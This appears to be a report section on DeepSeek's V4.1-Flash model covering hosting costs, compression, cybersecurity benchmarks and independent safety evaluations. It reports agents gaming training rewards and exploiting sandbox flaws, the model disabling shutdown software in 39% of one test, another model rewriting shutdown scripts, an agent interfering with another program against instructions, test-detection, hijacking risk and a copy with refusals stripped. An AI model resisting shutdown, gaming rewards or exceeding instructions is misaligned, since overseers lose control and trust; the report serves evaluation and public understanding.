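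DeepSeek's API returns a system fingerprint with each response, a code that identifies the setup behind it. Developers who record the code can see when the setup has changed, which helps them decide when to run the test, but they can't tell from the code whether the weights changed or only the server software.

Some people detect changes by running their own tests. In November, 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) reported that a developer of the agent program LobeHub had rerun a private set of 50 tasks on V4-Pro. The model passed 32, up from 24 for the August version, although DeepSeek had announced no update. 快科技 concluded that DeepSeek was quietly testing V4.1-Pro.

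The evidence for that is suggestive at best. If eight tasks improved and none got worse, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If 14 improved and six got worse, the net gain would be the same, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time. A tester should therefore keep each task's result as well as the total.

The scoring also magnifies small changes. The gap came mainly from tasks the model had to complete three times in a row. If all the tasks were equally hard, the success rate on a single try would only need to increase from 78% to 86% for that measure to rise from 48% to 64%.

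### What open weights allow

Because the weights of both versions are public, a hospital or a school could test one version thoroughly and run it for years, whatever DeepSeek does with its API.

Other companies can also keep an old model in service. In October, Yotta Labs still sold access to V4-Flash and didn't yet offer V4.1-Flash.

Switching to another host may also change how the model behaves. One developer in the Hacker News discussion complained of endless loops and invalid tool calls from V4-Flash. Another said this never happened on DeepSeek's API and blamed hosts that store the weights less precisely. These are anecdotes, but a customer who switches hosts to avoid a change should run the regression test on the new host too, and ask which version and precision it uses.

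### Disk space, memory and hardware

vLLM breaks down the model's 511 GB on disk as follows, in GiB (one GiB is about 1.07 GB):

| Component | Numbers stored | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, including those of the drafter | 557.2 billion | 259.5 GiB | 55% |
| Engram tables | 196.6 billion | 183.1 GiB | 39% |
| Scaling factors | 23.6 billion | 21.9 GiB | 5% |
| Attention, routers and related parts | 7.4 billion | 6.9 GiB | 1% |
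| Token tables and small parts | 2.0 billion | 3.9 GiB | 1% |

Engram, the lookup memory for common phrases, takes up a surprisingly large share of the model's storage because each of its numbers uses eight bits, while those in the experts use four.

vLLM suggests at least 614 GB of memory on the graphics chips. That figure is the size of the files plus a standard margin of 20%, so it is a planning rule and not a measured limit. The margin leaves room for working data such as the KV cache, which is small compared with the weights.

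Hosts can get by with less on the chips if they move the Engram tables to the server's ordinary memory, which doesn't change the output. vLLM's guide covers several such setups:

| Chips | Memory per chip | Outcome with Engram in ordinary memory |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | Works, with ample room for the cache |
| 4 AMD MI300X | 192 GB | Works |
| 2 AMD MI300X | 192 GB | Doesn't start, 13.5 GiB short in one attempt |
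| 2 AMD MI325X | 256 GB | Works, with a small cache |
| 2 AMD MI355X | 288 GB | Works, and is the default |

The four H200s have 564 GB of memory in total, less than the suggested minimum. Yotta Labs had advised against planning around that setup until someone published a working configuration, which vLLM has since done.

V4-Flash ran on two H200s, according to Yotta Labs, so the move to V4.1-Flash raised the cost of self-hosting considerably. The October update doesn't raise it further. vLLM did its hardware checks with the September weights, but the memory figures should still apply because the new files have the same layout and size.

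Few people will save money by hosting the model themselves. If four suitable chips cost $12 an hour to rent, they would have to generate 20 million tokens an hour, or about 5,600 per second, to match DeepSeek's off-peak price for output, ignoring input. That equals 24 users each receiving 230 tokens per second without a break. A company with steady traffic might reach that rate, but one person with a coding agent would not. DeepSeek has much larger customers in mind, and in its September announcement it invited anyone planning a deployment with 2,000 graphics chips and a storage cluster to get in touch.

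### Compressed versions

Volunteers and small companies often publish compressed copies of open models for people with less hardware. They mostly use quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Rounding a weight from eight bits to four halves the storage it needs but makes it less exact, and these small errors can add up and change the model's output.

Many of these copies use GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. AMAImedia's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-FP8-GGUF*, for example, is a conversion of the September version. A GGUF file may not be much smaller than the original, because a conversion can keep most of the precision.

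Older DeepSeek models give some idea of what compression can do. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V3.1* (2025) reduced a 715 GB model to 245 GB by storing many of its weights in about two bits each. A three-bit version scored 75.6% on Aider Polyglot, a coding test, so a heavily compressed model can still write useful code. Unsloth, which makes the compressed files, ran the test itself.

V4.1-Flash is harder to shrink because DeepSeek already stores its experts in four bits, as it does with V4-Flash. Unsloth's guide to V4-Flash lists a lossless version at 162 GB and a three-bit version at 103 GB, which is only 36% smaller.

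Based on a rough estimate from the component sizes, storing V4.1-Flash's experts in three bits would save about 70 GB and leave a model of around 440 GB. Cutting the Engram tables to four bits as well would bring it down to about 340 GB. Even with two-bit experts and four-bit tables, it would still need roughly 270 GB of memory, more than almost any personal computer has.

Little is known about how much quality V4.1-Flash would lose from compression. Results for V3.1 are a poor guide because that model started at about eight bits per weight and had more precision to spare. Short tests may also understate the damage for agents, because mistakes accumulate over many steps. If compression lowered the chance of getting each step right from 99.5% to 99%, the chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake would fall from 78% to 61%.

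## What is known about its cybersecurity ability and its safety?

In DeepSeek's own tests, the September version was good at reproducing software flaws but much weaker at turning them into working attacks. DeepSeek published no cybersecurity scores for the October version. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group, tested how the October version behaves as an agent. It found the model safer than earlier V4 models, but 39% of the time in one test, the model disabled software intended to shut it down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

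### Cybersecurity scores

DeepSeek ran three cybersecurity tests in September:

| Test | V4.1-Flash, September | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 88.1 | not listed | 84.5 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 76.7 |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 62.8 | not listed | 74.3 | not listed | 56.4 | 30.9 |
| ExploitGym | 15.3 | 22.1 | 33.7 | 15.0 | 5.4 | 1.8 |

CyberGym tests whether an agent can use the description of a known flaw in a real program to produce an input that triggers it. SEC-Bench Pro follows an earlier test, SEC-bench, in which agents reproduced and repaired real flaws. ExploitGym requires a working attack, which is usually much harder than triggering a flaw because taking control of a program involves far more than making it crash.

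The September version beat GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, trailed it by 11.5 points on SEC-Bench Pro and scored less than half as high on ExploitGym. So it comes close to the closed models at reproducing flaws, but not at exploiting them.

DeepSeek claims a new state of the art among open models. The October version leads GLM-5.3 by 3.6 points on CyberGym and a negligible 0.3 on ExploitGym. On October 16, the day before that version came out, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranked GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model on Epoch's own cybersecurity scale, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

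The October version may well be better at cybersecurity than the September one, since new weights alone can make a large difference. When DeepSeek retrained V4-Flash in July, its CyberGym score rose from 38.7 to 76.7, according to DeepSeek's model card, and its Terminal-Bench 2.1 score rose by 21 points. The October update also raised scores on coding-agent tests, which draw on many of the same skills. The model still has plenty of room to improve on ExploitGym, though little on CyberGym.

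### Outside tests of cybersecurity

Enclave, a security company, tested the September version on its own hacking benchmark. Tsarimi (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model*, reports that the model broke into all 11 vulnerable targets, in runs that cost $4.65. It failed on all four targets that Enclave had repaired, which suggests that the successes were real. In five cases the model got in by a route that Enclave hadn't planned. The sample is small, and Enclave built the targets itself.

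Government institutes have tested the preview version of V4-Pro. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On short tasks, V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On a simulated company network that had no active defenders and would take an expert about 20 hours to break into, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model released seven months before it. A full run of 100 million tokens would have cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro at DeepSeek's prices, compared with roughly $85 for Opus 4.5.

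In the US, CAISI estimated that V4-Pro could solve 32% of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5.

Both results probably understate what V4.1-Flash can do. DeepSeek gave the V4-Pro preview only 52.7 on CyberGym, far below the September version's 88.1.

In November, K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026) reported that a DeepSeek model came slightly behind Daybreak, OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity model, in a network-hacking test by Vals AI. The model could have been the October version, which was DeepSeek's newest at the time, or V4-Pro.

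### Shortcuts in training and testing

DeepSeek says that during training, its agents frequently tried to earn rewards without doing the task as intended. Some exploited recently disclosed vulnerabilities in the systems they ran on. Others accidentally damaged their environment, for example by deleting files the system needed.

DeepSeek runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted permissions and network access. If an agent crashes its sandbox, DeepSeek counts the attempt as a failure and sends the training process a signal about the damage.

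Group-based training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, so it matters whether crashes are counted. Suppose that out of eight attempts, three succeed, three fail and two crash. If the developer discards the crashes, they have no effect on training. If they count as zero, the average reward is 0.375, so both crashed attempts fall below it and training discourages whatever the agent did in them.

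This does nothing about shortcuts that work and go unnoticed, because those attempts earn the full reward. DeepSeek's precautions didn't stop the model from looking for loopholes in the September tests, including CyberGym. Some of the model's CyberGym score of 88.1 may therefore come from solutions that the test's designers didn't intend. In most tests, such solutions would make the score too high, but a hacking score is harder to interpret because finding an unplanned way in is part of the skill, as Enclave's five unexpected break-ins show.

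Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an outside evaluation, found similar behaviour in V4-Pro. The model showed some tendency to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, although few of the attempts amounted to actual shortcuts.

### Safety evaluations

DeepSeek's September technical report covers architecture, training and capability but has no chapter on safety. Its only advice on the cybersecurity results is to use them responsibly, for instance to find and repair flaws. All eleven scores in the October table measure capability rather than safety.

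DeepSeek may have done more testing than it published. Chang and Hsiao report in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that the company completed an internal evaluation of severe risks in 2025 and kept the results private.

DeepSeek has since paid for a public safety evaluation by Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China. Concordia AI tested the August version of V4-Pro and published its findings on November 26. The two agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no say over the findings. Concordia AI concluded that V4-Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest open and closed models in all five areas it examined: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. Its main concerns about misuse were cyberattacks and biology. V4-Pro could help a user find and exploit flaws, but it couldn't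 carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

That last finding is less reassuring for V4.1-Flash, since the September version scored nearly three times as high as V4-Pro on ExploitGym.

Concordia AI also tested models against attackers who keep adapting their requests to get past refusals. V4-Pro's safety scores dropped by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails (extra protections around the model) improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, but people who run their own copy can leave them out.

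### What Fangcun found in the October version

Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of the October version acting as an agent. According to InternetUA's *Недоліки відкритості* (2026), the model tried to hide its actions less often than earlier versions, explained its reasoning more openly and responded better to people in a vulnerable state of mind. It also did better than earlier V4 models in scenarios involving blackmail and dangerous tools.

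The 39% figure comes from a test in which the model learned that a shutdown was imminent. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but they don't always work. In another long task, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, although Fangcun had told it not to interfere. The researchers wrote that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution".

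Concordia AI saw something similar in V4-Pro, which rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. The 39% and 40% figures come from different models and test set-ups, so their similarity may be a coincidence. The problem is not limited to DeepSeek. InternetUA reports that OpenAI described an internal research model that broke into a cryptocurrency wallet, against instructions, to get what it needed for a programming task.

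The shutdown results are hard to interpret because both groups found that the models often seemed to recognise a test. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes this as a wider problem with Chinese models. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may treat the shutdown as part of a puzzle and work around it, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 39%. Fangcun also worries that a model could mistake a real situation for a test, though it found no direct evidence of harm from this.

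Fangcun used DeepSeek's public API from October 4 to 25 and had no private access, so its tests before October 17 can't have been of the October version. They were presumably of the older models it used for comparison.

Fangcun received no money or free computing from DeepSeek. It recommends checking minor updates as carefully as major ones, and the October version's wide use supports that advice. In its first week, the version was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, processing 33.6 trillion tokens. AsiaOne carried Fangcun's findings on October 28, eleven days after the release.

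### Hijacking and censorship

Fangcun reports that the October version could follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. This may refer to hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, so that it obeys the attacker instead of the user. It may also mean that the model deceived people when told to.

CAISI's evaluation of V4-Pro covers only capability and cost. Its 2025 evaluation of older DeepSeek models also tested for hijacking and censorship. Those models were much easier to hijack than American models and more likely to repeat misleading claims that favour the Chinese government. DeepSeek has changed its models too much since then for those results to be much of a guide to V4.1-Flash. A company that plans to let the October version read outside email should run its own hijacking test first.

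### Removing the refusals

A company that offers a model only through an API can monitor its use, block requests, ban customers and withdraw the model. AISI points out that once the weights are public, the developer has none of these controls over copies that people run themselves. Each copy keeps the effects of training to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo them.

An incident in November shows how thoroughly. An intruder replaced the V4.1-Flash model offered by Prime Intellect, an American hosting company, with a modified copy that anyone could download. The swap lasted a little over two days. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* compares how often the two refused prompts from three standard sets of harmful requests:

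| Test set | Prompts | Refused by the original | Refused by the modified copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 98 | 1 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 304 | 2 |
| HarmBench | 240 | 198 | 0 |

The modified copy, with its refusals removed, did as well as the original on GPQA Diamond and on τ-bench, a test of agents. Prime Intellect doesn't specify whether the copy was based on the September or the October version. An American startup, Abliteration AI, released a modified copy of the October version on October 24, within a week of the update, InternetUA reports.

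The original V4.1-Flash has quite good refusal rates, so DeepSeek clearly trained it to decline plainly harmful requests. Those rates don't measure how well it would resist a persistent attacker, and V4-Pro resisted such attackers poorly.

### Who gains from open weights?

Defenders can use the model as well as attackers. A hospital can use V4.1-Flash to look for flaws in its own software without sending code to another company. A volunteer software project may be unable to join a restricted programme such as OpenAI's Daybreak, but it can afford DeepSeek's prices. AISI also notes that some safety research requires access to a model's weights.

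However, attackers and defenders don't benefit equally from having the same model. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received the update. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender with the same model can write the fix sooner, but still has to get it onto millions of computers. Defenders have an advantage before a program is released, when only they can see the code.

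Another argument for openness is that holding back one model achieves little when similar ones are available. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) attributes a related view to the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. In Uren's reading, the agencies no longer believe that anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands, so organisations should prepare.

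This is a fairly strong defence of releasing V4.1-Flash in particular. GLM-5.3 was already available with similar scores, and a stronger open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on AISI's new simulated networks. But every developer can defend a release by pointing to the others' models, so the argument does little to show whether releasing such models openly is wise in general.

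A longer gap gives defenders more time. While only closed models have a new ability, their developers can limit who uses it, and defenders with access can look for flaws first. AISI put this head start at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, and said in December that it had broadly held. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months is near the upper end of AISI's July range.

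The October version's added risk probably comes more from its price than from any new ability. An attack that works once in a hundred tries is impractical at $85 a try but affordable at $1. The lower price also helps a defender who wants to check a hundred programs. If later tests show that the model is more dangerous than it now appears, DeepSeek can replace it on its own API but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.
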